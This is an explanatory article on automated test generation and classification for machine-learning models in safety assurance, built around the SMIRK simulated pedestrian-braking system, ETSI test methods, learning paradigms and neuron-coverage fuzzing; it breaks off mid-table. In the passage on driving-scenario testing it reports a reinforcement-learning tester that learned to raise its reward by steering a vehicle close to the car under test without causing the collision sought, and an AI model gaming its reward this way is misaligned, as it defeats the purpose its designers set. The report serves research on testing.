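# Automated test definition and test classification for machine learning models in safety assurance

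## What is a test of a machine learning model, and why automate it?

Safety assurance is the work of gathering evidence that a system will not cause unacceptable harm in its intended use. A machine learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training data and not from rules a programmer wrote. When a system contains one, most of the evidence has to come from testing, in which engineers run the model on chosen inputs and check what it does. Mathematical proof would be stronger evidence, but its use is limited. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), formal methods can certify that a network resists some narrow classes of tampering with its input, but they do not scale to large networks. A model can meet far more inputs than people could write down and judge one by one, so engineers use programs to make tests and sort the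 results. Many of those programs are learned models too.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a small driver-assistance system, SMIRK, together with the full safety argument for its machine-learned part. SMIRK's only function is to brake hard when the car is about to hit a pedestrian. It runs only in a simulator, and its makers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. A radar tracks objects ahead. When the time to collision drops below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that draws a box around anything it recognises as a pedestrian. A second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check that the detection is plausible (for instance, that the pedestrian is not in the air) before the system brakes. SMIRK's stated operating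 conditions, or operational design domain, are deliberately easy: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The pedestrian detector is the *model under test*, the model whose safety is in question, rather than one that helps to test it. What it must do follows from one requirement, that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team identified two hazards from this. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian may die, though the driver can still brake. Ghost braking, where the car stops hard for a traffic cone or for nothing, can also kill, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team then set numerical limits. For example, the detector may miss no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and produce no more than one false detection per thousand images.

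A *test case* is an input or scenario together with the criterion for judging the response. A photograph of a road becomes a test case when somebody adds that the detector must find the woman at the left edge. *Towards a Common Testing Terminology for Software Engineering and Data Science Experts* (Jöckel, Bauer and colleagues, 2021) treats every labelled image in a test set as a test case, with the label as the expected outcome. For the car as a whole, the SMIRK team wrote scenarios in given-when-then form: given these positions and speeds, when the pedestrian crosses and the car is on a collision course, then SMIRK brakes.

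A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the response was right. For single images the team used a ratio of areas. If $A$ is the box that the detector draws and $B$ the reference box around the pedestrian, then

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Intersection over union measures how closely the detected box matches the reference box, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. A detection counts as correct at 0.5 or above and as a false positive below that. In two of the team's example images, the detector found a real pedestrian but scored only 0.3 and 0.4. One of the reference boxes was itself doubtful, because what was probably a single pixel of the person had stretched it downwards. Both detections failed the test, yet braking would have been right if either pedestrian had been on a collision course. The oracle for the simulated drives instead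 checks whether the car brakes when it would otherwise hit the pedestrian and doesn't brake for a cone. A model can therefore fail the overlap test on a frame where the car still responds correctly.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for SMIRK's learned component draws on 34 items prescribed by AMLAS, a method from the University of York, and only some of these are test results. To make the test results credible evidence, the team kept one data set out of training, and engineers who had no part in building the model led the tests on that data.

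### What ordinary software testing takes for granted

Most of the routine for testing ordinary software does not apply to a trained network. In that routine, a tester checks code against a written specification. When a test fails, a developer finds the faulty line, repairs it and runs the test again.

Inspecting a machine learning model's code reveals few of its faults. According to ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European standards body, the code is generic and fairly simple, while the parameters produced by training are a major origin of failures and nearly impossible to test systematically. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background, which it had learned from the training pictures and which appeared nowhere in its code.

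Nobody has a full specification of what a machine learning model should do. SMIRK's requirements mention pedestrians, but no document defines which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian. The model has to learn this from training examples, which cover only some of the possibilities. ETSI calls a road an "open context", a setting that nobody can describe correctly in every detail. Testers therefore lack an objective basis for their tests and cannot tell when the test data represent the road completely. Engineers can still write statistical requirements. Jöckel and colleagues give the example of a sign recogniser that must detect stop signs with a probability of 91 per cent. A tester may also require confidence in the measurement, such as 99.9 per cent confidence that the true accuracy is at least 95 per cent.

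The inputs are practically unlimited. SMIRK's camera produces images of 752 by 480 pixels, and even in 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has more than 869,000 digits. Almost all of them are noise, so it makes more sense to count situations. The team described each pedestrian scenario by six properties (starting position, distance, appearance, walking speed, crossing angle and car speed) and split each into three to six coarse classes. That already gives 2,430 combinations, with only one pedestrian and no weather. The team then used a program to reduce these to 25 scenarios, intending to pair every class of each property with every class of every other property at least once. However, 25 scenarios are not quite enough, because six appearances and five crossing angles make thirty pairs and each scenario contains only one of them. For example, the published list has no child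 walking straight towards the car. Unless the team ruled some pairs out beforehand, the coverage is a little thinner than the paper claims, and such gaps are easy to overlook even in a set this small.

An error also means something different in a trained model than in conventional software. Software engineers distinguish a failure (the system does something wrong) from a fault (the flaw inside that caused it). For a trained model, ETSI accepts a "natural" error rate that training can lower to an acceptable level but not remove, so a failed test does not by itself indicate a fault. ETSI acknowledges that there is no sufficient definition of which deviations should count as individual failures. Jöckel and colleagues go further and hold that trained models have no equivalent of a fault. If a model misses its target, the developers build a new one and need a new test set, because what they learned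 from the old test set could influence the new model.

That seems too strong as a general rule. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, also counts flaws in the data or the training program as bugs, and people can repair some of these. But it is often unclear whether a failure comes from a flaw that can be repaired. SMIRK's developers, for example, trained the detector on three adult figures and kept the child figure for verification. If the detector misses the child in one frame, nobody can tell from that frame alone whether the miss is one that the 7 per cent limit permits or the first sign of a gap in the training data that somebody could fill.

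The SMIRK team dealt with part of this problem by adding a requirement that, in 99 per cent of runs of five consecutive images, the detector miss a pedestrian in at most one image. A detector that missed 7 per cent of frames independently would meet the per-frame limit but fail this requirement, because only about 96 per cent of its five-frame runs would contain at most one miss. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because neighbouring frames look alike.

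Even the familiar pass rate needs care. Dividing failed tests by all tests treats every test as equally important, whereas situations on the road are not equally common. ETSI proposes to weight each test case $i$ by the probability $p_i$ that its situation occurs:

$$\text{weighted failure share} = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{failed}} p_i}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{all}} p_i}$$

Suppose 2 tests in 100 fail. The unweighted share of failures is 2 per cent, but if those two situations make up a fifth of the total probability, the weighted share is 20 per cent. Calculating the weighted share requires knowing the $p_i$, but ETSI concedes that nobody knows the original distribution.

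### Making tests and sorting them

The work divides into two tasks. *Test definition* is the making of test cases, which covers both the choice of input or scenario and the choice of pass criterion. *Test classification* is the sorting of tests, and it has three senses that are easy to run together, because in each of them a program attaches a label to a test:

- Verdict: the program decides whether the model passed or failed. For SMIRK, this means deciding whether a box fits or whether the car braked when it should have.
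- Prediction: before anyone has run a test or labelled its input, the program estimates how much the test is worth. With a million unlabelled road images and money to label a thousand, the engineer wants the thousand most likely to expose a miss.
- Grouping: the program puts together failures that seem to share a cause, so that four hundred missed pedestrians become, say, a heap of children and a heap of people half out of the frame.

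These are working definitions, since neither phrase has a standard one. The *Certified Tester AI Testing (CT-AI) Syllabus* (Dussa-Zieger, Henschelchen and colleagues, 2021), the curriculum of an international body that certifies software testers, has separate headings for using AI to generate test cases, analyse reported defects, optimise suites of repeated tests and predict defects, but none called "test definition" or "test classification". Zhang and colleagues likewise divide the work into input generation, oracles, prioritisation and the analysis of bug reports. The distinctions are thus in common use even though the two umbrella terms are not, and they matter in practice because each task gives a learning program different feedback.

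Zhang and colleagues also distinguish testing machine learning from using machine learning to run tests. Both apply when a learned program tests a learned model. The tester then has its own error rate, so an engineer who sees a failed test has to work out whether the model or the tester was wrong.

### The test methods ETSI lists

The ETSI document describes eleven methods. Most come from ordinary software testing, and ETSI discusses how far each one transfers to machine learning.

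| Method | What testers do |
|---|---|
| Requirements-based testing | Break written requirements down into test cases |
| Risk-based testing | Spend the most effort where a failure would do the most harm |
| Search-based testing | Let an optimiser, such as a genetic algorithm, look for revealing inputs |
| Combinatorial testing | Cover all pairs (or triples) of parameter values with few tests |
| Probabilistic testing | Draw inputs according to how likely situations are, and analyse the results statistically |
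| Metamorphic testing | Change an input in a known way and check whether the output obeys a rule |
| Differential testing | Run two implementations that should agree and look for differences |
| Testing by adversarial attacks | Alter an input very slightly so that the model gets it wrong |
| Reviews | Have experts read code, data, models and documents |
| Static analysis | Scan code, data and models with tools, without running the system |
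| A/B testing | Assign users or data at random to two variants and compare the results |

The methods in this list do different jobs. Search-based and combinatorial testing are mainly ways of choosing inputs, and a tester who uses them still needs an oracle to judge the outputs. Metamorphic and differential testing help decide whether a test passes when nobody has specified the correct output, which is known as the oracle problem. Risk-based testing ranks tests before anyone runs them. Reviews and static analysis do not run the model, so they produce evidence but not test cases in the sense above.

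ETSI recognises that the methods have limits. Combinatorial testing needs somebody to divide up the input space first, as the SMIRK team did. Differential testing can miss an error that both implementations share. ETSI judges that metamorphic testing is not yet scalable or efficient enough for comprehensive testing. Researchers also haven't settled how much testing is enough. Some have proposed counting how many of a network's neurons the tests activate, but ETSI cites work that found only a limited correlation between such counts and robustness.

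### Where the human effort goes

Someone has to write the scenarios. For SMIRK, people used judgement to choose the six properties and their classes from the requirements. A program then picked the combinations, and another automated step made a variant of each scenario by randomly shifting its numbers by up to 10 per cent. The variants needed no new labels, because the simulator could still determine whether the car would hit the pedestrian without braking.

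Labelling is the larger burden when the images come from real cameras, because a person has to draw a box around each object and name it. The National Academies note that a missing or badly placed box in a training image can damage the model's performance. Jöckel and colleagues point out that some labels are hard to get at all, such as whether a cancer therapy succeeded. The SMIRK team avoided labelling by hand because its simulator records where it places the pedestrian. One portion of the development data held 27,843 images. Assuming a quick ten seconds per image, drawing those boxes by hand would have taken about 77 hours. But synthetic images are less realistic, and Jöckel and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far results on them carry over to real ones.

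Examining the failures is the last step of testing and gets the least attention. Test reports for models usually give a total, such as accuracy, without listing which cases failed. But someone had to look at individual images to discover that a low overlap score could come from a doubtful reference box. On a set of 27,843 pedestrian images, a detector that missed 7 per cent would produce roughly 1,900 failures to examine, and a program that sorted them into a few dozen groups would save most of that work.

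All of this work has to be repeated for every new version of the model, and ETSI warns that a change to the training data may invalidate existing tests. ETSI concludes that manual testing is not enough for deep networks and wants every step automated, from identifying test cases to evaluating the results, though it acknowledges that generated tests may not cover all real-world cases.

Automation saves much less work on the decisions behind the tests. The SMIRK team chose the overlap threshold of 0.5 after discussion, and a program can apply it to any number of images, but doing so doesn't show whether the threshold is a good one. ETSI's example of a metamorphic rule has the same weakness. It suggests that mirroring a handwritten digit, left to right or top to bottom, should not change the model's output. That is reasonable for an 8 but doubtful for a 2, so a program that applied the rule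 to every digit would report failures where the model had made no error.

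## Which kind of learning suits which testing task?

A learning program needs feedback, meaning a signal that marks one answer as better than another. The main kinds of machine learning, or learning paradigms, use different signals, and testing tasks differ in which signals are available. A simulator can measure how close a car came to hitting a pedestrian, whereas unlabelled road photographs don't show which ones a detector will get wrong. A reasonable way to choose a paradigm for a testing task is therefore by what feedback is available and how hard it is to collect.

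### Five kinds of learning

*Supervised learning* trains a model on examples that come with the right answer, or label. The model then predicts the answer for new examples, either a category (classification) or a number (regression). In testing, the training examples are usually earlier test runs with a recorded result. Fontes and Gay (2023), in *The Integration of Machine Learning into Automated Test Generation*, point out that such a model does not learn from new mistakes after training, so it keeps making the same errors until somebody retrains it on better data.

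*Unsupervised learning* looks for structure in data without needing labels, for example by clustering similar items or picking out items unlike the rest. A person still has to examine the clusters to work out what they mean.

*Semi-supervised learning* usually means training on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Fontes and Gay use the term mainly for adversarial learning, which trains two competing networks. The generator produces fake examples, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. Each network's output serves as feedback for the other, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Such a generator can turn a daytime road image into a night-time one. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2025) uses a generator to separate an input's content from its style, and uses these components to create inputs near the point where a model's answer changes.

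*Reinforcement learning* replaces the right answer with a score. A program (the agent) observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over the whole sequence. Q-learning, a common version, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

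$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the next state, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. The term with $\max$ makes the method useful for sequences. If a crash earns a large reward, that term passes some of the credit back to the earlier steps that led to the crash.

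*Pre-trained generative models* are networks already trained on large collections of text or images to produce similar text or images. Large language models are the best-known example. A tester can give one an instruction in words, without supplying any training data. However, its training included no feedback about the particular model under test, so it gets such feedback only if the tester runs the generated tests and passes the results back.

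### Matching the feedback to the task

Supervised learning suits both deciding whether a test passed and predicting whether a test will fail, because both tasks assign a label to a new test and old test results already carry that label. A program that gives verdicts can use the response of the model under test, while one that predicts outcomes has only the input or the scenario settings. Reinforcement learning adds little for verdicts, because rewarding a correct verdict requires someone who knows it, and that person could supply it as a label instead.

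Searching for dangerous scenarios provides a different kind of feedback. Nobody knows in advance which moves by a pedestrian or another car will cause a crash, so there are no right answers to learn from, but a simulator can score every attempt. If the tester also has to make choices while the scenario unfolds, reinforcement learning is the natural candidate. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (Haq et al., 2022) makes the same case for software that people use in steps, such as a web shop where the customer opens the site, fills a cart and then pays.

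Unsupervised learning suits grouping failures and spotting unfamiliar inputs, because both tasks need only the inputs. For written requirements, only the generative models can start from text without a special training set, but weaknesses in the text carry over into their output. *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements* (Orimoloye and Reza, 2026) names ambiguity and imprecision as the main difficulty. It compares existing approaches on six quality criteria and finds none that fully meets all six.

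| Task | Feedback available | Suitable paradigm | Typical failure | Alternative without learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decide pass or fail | Past responses with verdicts | Supervised | Repeats the errors in its labels | Fixed rule, or the simulator's own record |
| Predict which tests will fail | Past runs with outcomes | Supervised | Too few failures to learn from | Random sampling |
| Find one bad input | A score for each input | Often none; adversarial for realistic images | Makes inputs that could not occur | Evolutionary search |
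| Steer a scenario as it unfolds | A score during and after each run | Reinforcement | Raises the score without causing failures | Random generation, or evolutionary search over whole scenarios |
| Group failures, spot unfamiliar inputs | Unlabelled inputs | Unsupervised | Groups by appearance instead of cause | Sorting by known properties |
| Turn requirements into tests | Written text | Pre-trained generative | Misreads or invents a requirement | Manual breakdown plus combinatorial design |

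Random sampling needs little computation and no training, but Fontes and Gay note that it may reach only a small and uneven part of a large input space. Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate tests, scores them, and alters and recombines the best. It uses the same kind of score as reinforcement learning, but it normally changes a whole test between runs instead of reacting during a run.

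These methods can also be combined. In 25 of the 124 publications that Fontes and Gay reviewed, learning improved an existing test generator rather than replacing it. For instance, some researchers trained a model to predict the score that an evolutionary search would otherwise need heavy computation to measure. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Software Engineering* (2025) describes RIGAA, a tool that combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search to test autonomous systems.

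### What 124 publications used

The match above is an argument from first principles. Fontes and Gay provide the best available count of what researchers have done. They searched four databases in March 2023 and found 3,227 articles that mentioned both test generation and machine learning. Filtering by keyword and removing duplicates and surveys left 1,192. They read these for relevance, kept 119, and found five more in the bibliographies of those 119.

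Supervised learning accounts for 61 per cent of the sample, reinforcement learning for 34 per cent, semi-supervised learning for 3 per cent and unsupervised learning for 2 per cent. Adding up the individual entries in the study by task gives this picture:

| What the program produces | Publications | Supervised | Reinforcement | Semi-supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of a whole system | 33 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
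| Tests through a graphical interface | 24 | 7 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Tests of a single code unit | 11 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Performance tests | 9 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Combinatorial tests | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pass or fail verdicts | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected outputs | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metamorphic relations and other properties | 10 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern fits the argument. All 32 publications that predict a verdict or an expected output use supervised learning. Reinforcement learning is the most common kind for testing graphical interfaces, where a tester often has to click through several screens to reach the interesting one, and for testing performance, where the computer can measure the score itself. The semi-supervised column is small partly because of the definition used. At least two publications spread labels from labelled examples to similar unlabelled ones. Most people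 would call this semi-supervised, but Fontes and Gay count both publications as supervised.

However, these counts show what researchers tried and are weak evidence of what works best. Most of the publications give no reason for their choice of technique, and few compare it with an alternative. Toy examples are the test subjects in 44 per cent of them. Five of the 20 publications on expected outputs use a function that classifies a triangle by its three side lengths and has only four possible outputs. Most publications do not use a shared benchmark, and only 33 per cent provide open code or the material needed to repeat the work. The 17 publications on graphical interfaces therefore show that reinforcement learning is popular there, but not that it works better than a supervised model or even random clicking.

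### The gap for learned models

Fontes and Gay studied the use of machine learning to test software and excluded research on testing machine learning systems. They included a few borderline cases, such as tests of driving models and of an object detector, but the support for extending the pattern to learned models is mainly argument rather than direct evidence.

The argument holds fairly well for the broad match, because a recorded verdict is a label whether a programmer wrote the software under test or a training run produced it. But the transfer to trained models looks doubtful in three respects, to varying degrees.

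More than half of the 42 reinforcement learning publications reward the agent for some form of coverage, such as reaching new screens or new lines of code. These rewards don't suit an image model, which has no screens and executes the same code for almost any image. The nearest substitute is the number of activated neurons, but ETSI reported that this correlates only weakly with robustness. The usual rewards are therefore much less useful for testing models that process one input at a time. Driving simulators still offer a good reward because distances and collisions are easy to measure.

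Failure predictors may also become outdated faster for machine learning models than for ordinary software. A change to ordinary software is often local, so most old test results remain informative. Retraining a network can change its behaviour on any input, and developers usually retrain to remove the failures that the predictor learned from.

With generative models, the problem is what to put in the prompt. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 26 articles on using such models as oracles or to write oracles, and reported that 75 per cent of the prompts contained the program under test. For a neural network, that would mean including millions of numbers that no one can read, so the tester has to use requirements and documentation instead. This may have one advantage, since a model that sees faulty code might write a test that the faulty code passes. Fontes and Gay cannot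 settle whether it does, because only four of the 124 publications they reviewed used a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

Newer reviews cover parts of the gap. *Artificial Intelligence in Software Testing and Beyond* (Lisaru and Kifor, 2026) covers 72 papers, including 32 on AI for testing and 15 on testing AI, but treats the two as separate themes. The quality of the papers was no better than Fontes and Gay had found. Only three were industrial studies, 18 shared their artefacts and 33 reported no empirical metrics. *Testing Machine Learning and Deep Learning Systems* (2025) concentrates on learned models, but sorts the methods by whether the tester examines the data, the outputs or the internals. *Testing reinforcement learning systems*, by Sunba, Hassine and Ahmed, reviews 49 studies up to May 2025 and sorts them by objective, generation method, oracle and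 adequacy measure.

*Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) is closest to the subject. In it, both the tester and the system under test can be learned models, including object detectors, but it covers only one paradigm and one application. Among reviews of language models, *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) excludes tests of language models from its scope, and *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) classifies its tools by mechanism, such as prompting, retrieval or feedback from running the tests. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a count of which learning paradigms are used for each task in testing learned models.

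### Choosing for the pedestrian detector

Often the answer is to use no learning, as with SMIRK, the simulated emergency-braking system. Its simulator already records positions and collisions, so a simple rule can give the verdict, and a learned model would at best reproduce the rule's verdicts. The rule no longer works once the images come from a real camera, because those records are missing. A supervised verdict model would then have to find the pedestrians itself, so it would be a second pedestrian detector and might well fail on the same images as the first.

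Supervised learning is better suited to predicting misses than to predicting ghost braking. On a set of 27,843 images, a detector at its 7 per cent miss limit would supply roughly 1,900 misses to learn from. At the permitted one false detection per thousand images, the same set would yield at most 28 examples for predicting ghost braking. An engineer who set aside a fifth of those to check the predictor would have about 22 for training and six for checking, which is too few to justify much trust in it.

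Reinforcement learning has little to do in the scenarios as the team wrote them. The team fixed all six properties of each scenario in advance, so the tester makes one choice and then watches. With a single step there is no next state, and the Q-learning rule shrinks to

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\left[r - Q(a)\right]$$

which is just a running average of the scores that each choice has earned. If each run took a minute, one computer could try all 2,430 combinations in under two days. Evolutionary search could then adjust the exact speeds and angles around the worst cases. If the pedestrian could instead hesitate or turn back in response to the car, the tester would face a sequence of choices and reinforcement learning would become worth trying.

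Unlabelled images are enough for two other tasks, grouping the 1,900 misses and checking whether a new image resembles the training data. A language model could propose scenarios from SMIRK's requirement about imminent collisions, such as a pedestrian who stops halfway, which the six properties do not cover. But the requirement does not define "imminent", and if the model used a number other than the team's four seconds, its tests would have the wrong pass criterion.

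### Where the match breaks down

Reinforcement learning can still suit some single-step problems. Spieker and Gotlieb, whose work is in the Fontes and Gay sample, used a one-step form called a contextual bandit to test an object detector. Their program repeatedly chose which metamorphic relation to apply from a list of candidates, rather than constructing images, and its reward was the number of faults found. A running average is sensible here because the same few options recur and the tester wants to spend more effort on the productive ones.

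The more serious exception comes from driving scenarios, where reinforcement learning ought to be at its best. Haq and colleagues had reported that their tester, MORLOT, beat random generation at making a simulated self-driving car break its safety requirements. Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the experiment and found that the comparison had been unfair. For the random tester, the default setting ignored the simulator's collision sensors and looked only at calculated distances, so it missed most of the collisions. With the sensors on for both, the advantage disappeared:

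| Route | MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

The numbers are average violations per four-hour run, over 20 runs. Giamattei and colleagues attributed the poor result partly to how MORLOT described a state, as the exact values of 19 variables. The same state almost never recurred, so MORLOT had nothing to base an estimate on. They then replaced the table of estimates with a neural network, which can treat similar states alike, and gave the agent the single goal of causing a collision with the vehicle in front. The new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random generation on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left turn. The reward rose as the two vehicles got closer, and the agent had learned to steer the front vehicle back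 towards the car under test without hitting it.

So besides a score and a sequence of choices, the task needs states that can be compared and a score that rises as a failure gets nearer. A table of paradigms can't show whether these conditions hold, so any such experiment should include a random baseline. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (2025), a second example, added a random baseline when it re-examined a tester that mutates inputs for models that make decisions in sequence. The tester did find faults, but the study advises against using the coverage model meant to guide its search.

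Fontes and Gay describe a paradox in using supervised learning to predict failures. The model needs many failing tests to learn from, but by the time a team has collected them, it has less need of the model. The paradox is weakest where labels are easy to obtain and both passes and failures are common. *Improving Deep Learning Library Testing with Machine Learning* (2026) trained classifiers to predict which inputs functions in the PyTorch and TensorFlow libraries would accept. A computer can label such examples by calling the function and checking whether the call fails. The classifiers were right on over 91 per cent of unseen data and raised an existing input generator's pass rate from 29.1 to 60.7 per cent.

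Safety failures are rarer than rejected function calls, so one option is to predict a graded outcome, such as the smallest gap between car and pedestrian. Every run then provides information, even if none ends in a crash. This works only if near misses and crashes have the same causes, which was apparently not the case on the left-turn route in the driving experiment.

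## How are test inputs generated for a model that answers one input at a time?

An image classifier gives one answer for each input, as does SMIRK's pedestrian detector. Because labelling new images takes a lot of work, most generators start from an example that already has a label (the seed) and change it on the assumption that the label still holds. They report a failure when the model's answer no longer matches that label. The methods below differ in how they choose the change and in how much information about the model under test they require.

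### Transforming labelled inputs

The simplest generator takes a labelled photograph, applies a change such as blur at a chosen strength, runs the model and compares the answer with the original label. It then repeats this with the next change or photograph. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, divides the usual image changes into three families. Linear changes adjust brightness or contrast. Affine changes shift, scale, shear or rotate the picture. Convolutional changes compute each new pixel from its neighbours and produce blur, fog or rain. Generators can change other inputs in similar ways, for example by replacing words with synonyms, adding noise to a recording, or giving source code extra statements that never run.

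This method needs only the model's answers and involves no optimisation unless the tester adds a search. Its pass criterion is a metamorphic relation, usually that the answer must stay the same. For a detector, the label sometimes has to change with the input. If the program shifts a road photograph ten pixels to the left, it must also shift the reference box around the pedestrian.

Changes of viewpoint are harder to produce. Shearing a photograph roughly imitates a tilted camera, but it can't show the side of a pedestrian that the camera never recorded. A simulator like SMIRK's can draw the scene from a new position and record the new bounding box.

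The strength of the change also matters, because dense fog hides a pedestrian who would be visible in light fog. Some tools therefore set limits, such as DeepHunter, which restricts how many pixels it changes and how much each pixel's value may change. Tight limits help keep the seed's label correct, but they also keep every test close to a seed. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) points out that large regions of valid inputs may then remain untested.

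### Coverage-guided fuzzing

Fuzzing bombards a program with randomly altered inputs. In the coverage-guided version, the fuzzer keeps any input that reaches code no earlier input had reached and alters it further. *TensorFuzz* (2018) claims to be the first work to apply this idea to neural networks. Guo and colleagues describe the loop in six steps:

1. Select seeds from a pool of inputs.
2. Decide which seed to alter next.
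3. Alter it.
4. Run the model on the result.
5. Check whether the answer is wrong.
6. Decide whether to keep the new input as a seed.

Coverage usually affects steps 2 and 6. Counting lines of code is useless here. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, found that for most of their models a single random input could execute all of the code while activating fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. A neuron is one of the network's small computing units, which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a single number. Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. For a set of tests $T$, a set of neurons $N$ and a threshold $t$,

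$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{|\{n \in N : \text{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for at least one } x \in T\}|}{|N|}$$

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, give an example with six neurons. For one input, four of them have outputs above 0, so coverage at $t=0$ is 4/6, or 67 per cent. Only one has an output above 0.75, so at that threshold coverage is 17 per cent. If a second input activates one of the two neurons that were silent at $t=0$, coverage rises to 5/6. (The formula in their paper says "for all" tests rather than "at least one". That must be a slip, since each added test could then only lower coverage.)

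DeepXplore combines this measure with a way to find errors without labels. Suppose two separately trained networks both classify a picture of a red car correctly. DeepXplore alters the picture so that one network becomes less confident in "car" while the other stays confident. At the same time, it tries to activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. In outline, it maximises

$$J(x) = \text{disagreement}(x) + \lambda \cdot \text{output of a silent neuron}(x)$$

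where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the coverage goal. It does this by repeating the step $x \leftarrow x + s\,\nabla_x J(x)$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that $J$ rises fastest, and $s$ is the size of the step. Training also follows gradients, but it holds the input fixed and changes the network's weights. DeepXplore holds the weights fixed and changes the input. Once the two networks disagree, at least one of them must be wrong.

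The tester needs full access to the networks to compute these gradients. Pei and colleagues ran DeepXplore on 15 models and found thousands of errors, averaging about one per second on a laptop. One driving network correctly steered left on a photograph but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. The generated inputs also reached 34.4 per cent higher neuron coverage than the same number of random inputs. However, DeepXplore optimizes for disagreement and coverage together, so these results don't show how much the coverage goal contributed to finding errors.

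### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search can do without gradients. It needs a fitness function, a score that shows how close each candidate is to causing a failure. For a classifier with correct label $y$, a simple choice is the margin

$$f(x) = p_y(x) - \max_{c \neq y} p_c(x)$$

where $p_c(x)$ is the model's confidence in class $c$. If the model gives a handwritten 5 a confidence of 0.80 for "5" and 0.15 for "3", the margin is 0.65. A variant that scores 0.48 and 0.45 has a margin of 0.03, so the search keeps it and breeds from it. When the margin drops below zero, the model has made an error. This version needs only confidence scores, but a tool that also rewards coverage has to read the neurons' outputs. DeepEvolution is one of these. It evolves combinations of image transformations and favours those that activate new neurons.

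The search can change a description of the input instead of its pixels. DeepJanus converts a handwritten digit into curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit. It rewards variety as well as errors, which makes the population less likely to fill up with near-copies of one failure. TACTIC evolves a description of the weather, uses a generative network to apply it to road images and searches for the conditions that change a driving model's steering angle the most.

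### Sampling from a generative model

A generative model can produce images that are not close copies of any seed. One common type, the variational autoencoder, has an encoder network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and a decoder network that rebuilds the image from the list. These lists form the *latent space*. Because the decoder has learned from real images, most points in this space should decode to a plausible image.

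Sinvad and Feature Perturbations both use a generative model to create test inputs. Sinvad encodes a seed input as a list of numbers, adds a random amount to one of them, decodes the result and runs the model under test on it. It keeps changes that make an error more likely or that produce neuron outputs unlike those seen in training. Feature Perturbations alters values inside the first layers of the generative network, which control broad features of the image. Both methods can work with only the confidence scores of the model under test, but the tester needs a good generative model of the same kind of data.

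| Method | What changes on each pass | What guides it | Access to the model under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation | Brightness, blur, weather or position | A fixed list or random choice | Answers only |
| Coverage-guided fuzzing | A seed from the pool | New internal behaviour, often together with errors | Neuron outputs, and weights if it uses gradients |
| Evolutionary search | A population of inputs or of their descriptions | A fitness score | Confidence scores, and neuron outputs if coverage counts |
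| Generative sampling | A point in latent space or a value inside the generator | Closeness to an error, or novelty | Confidence scores, and neuron outputs if novelty counts |

### Does coverage track fault finding?

Raising coverage is worthwhile only if it helps find more faults. Guo and colleagues identify this as the assumption behind the whole approach, but they list the link between coverage and testing goals as an open problem. Their tables contain 79 coverage criteria, and they connect a dip in publications in 2021 with growing doubts about the reliability of these criteria.

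*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) raised early doubts about these criteria, which divide a network's behaviour into small regions. It found that adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that fool a model, were spread throughout these regions, while natural images were very sparse. It therefore attributed earlier successes mainly to the deliberate search for adversarial examples rather than to high coverage.

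Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the link directly. They took two standard attack algorithms, which look for small changes that make a model wrong, and added a term that rewards spreading activity more evenly across each layer's neurons. By varying the settings they produced 2,095 test suites with over 200,000 images, for eight networks that recognised digits, classified small photographs or steered a car. They then checked whether suites with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects, with 64 results for each:

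| Quality of the test suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attacks that succeed | 2 | 33 |
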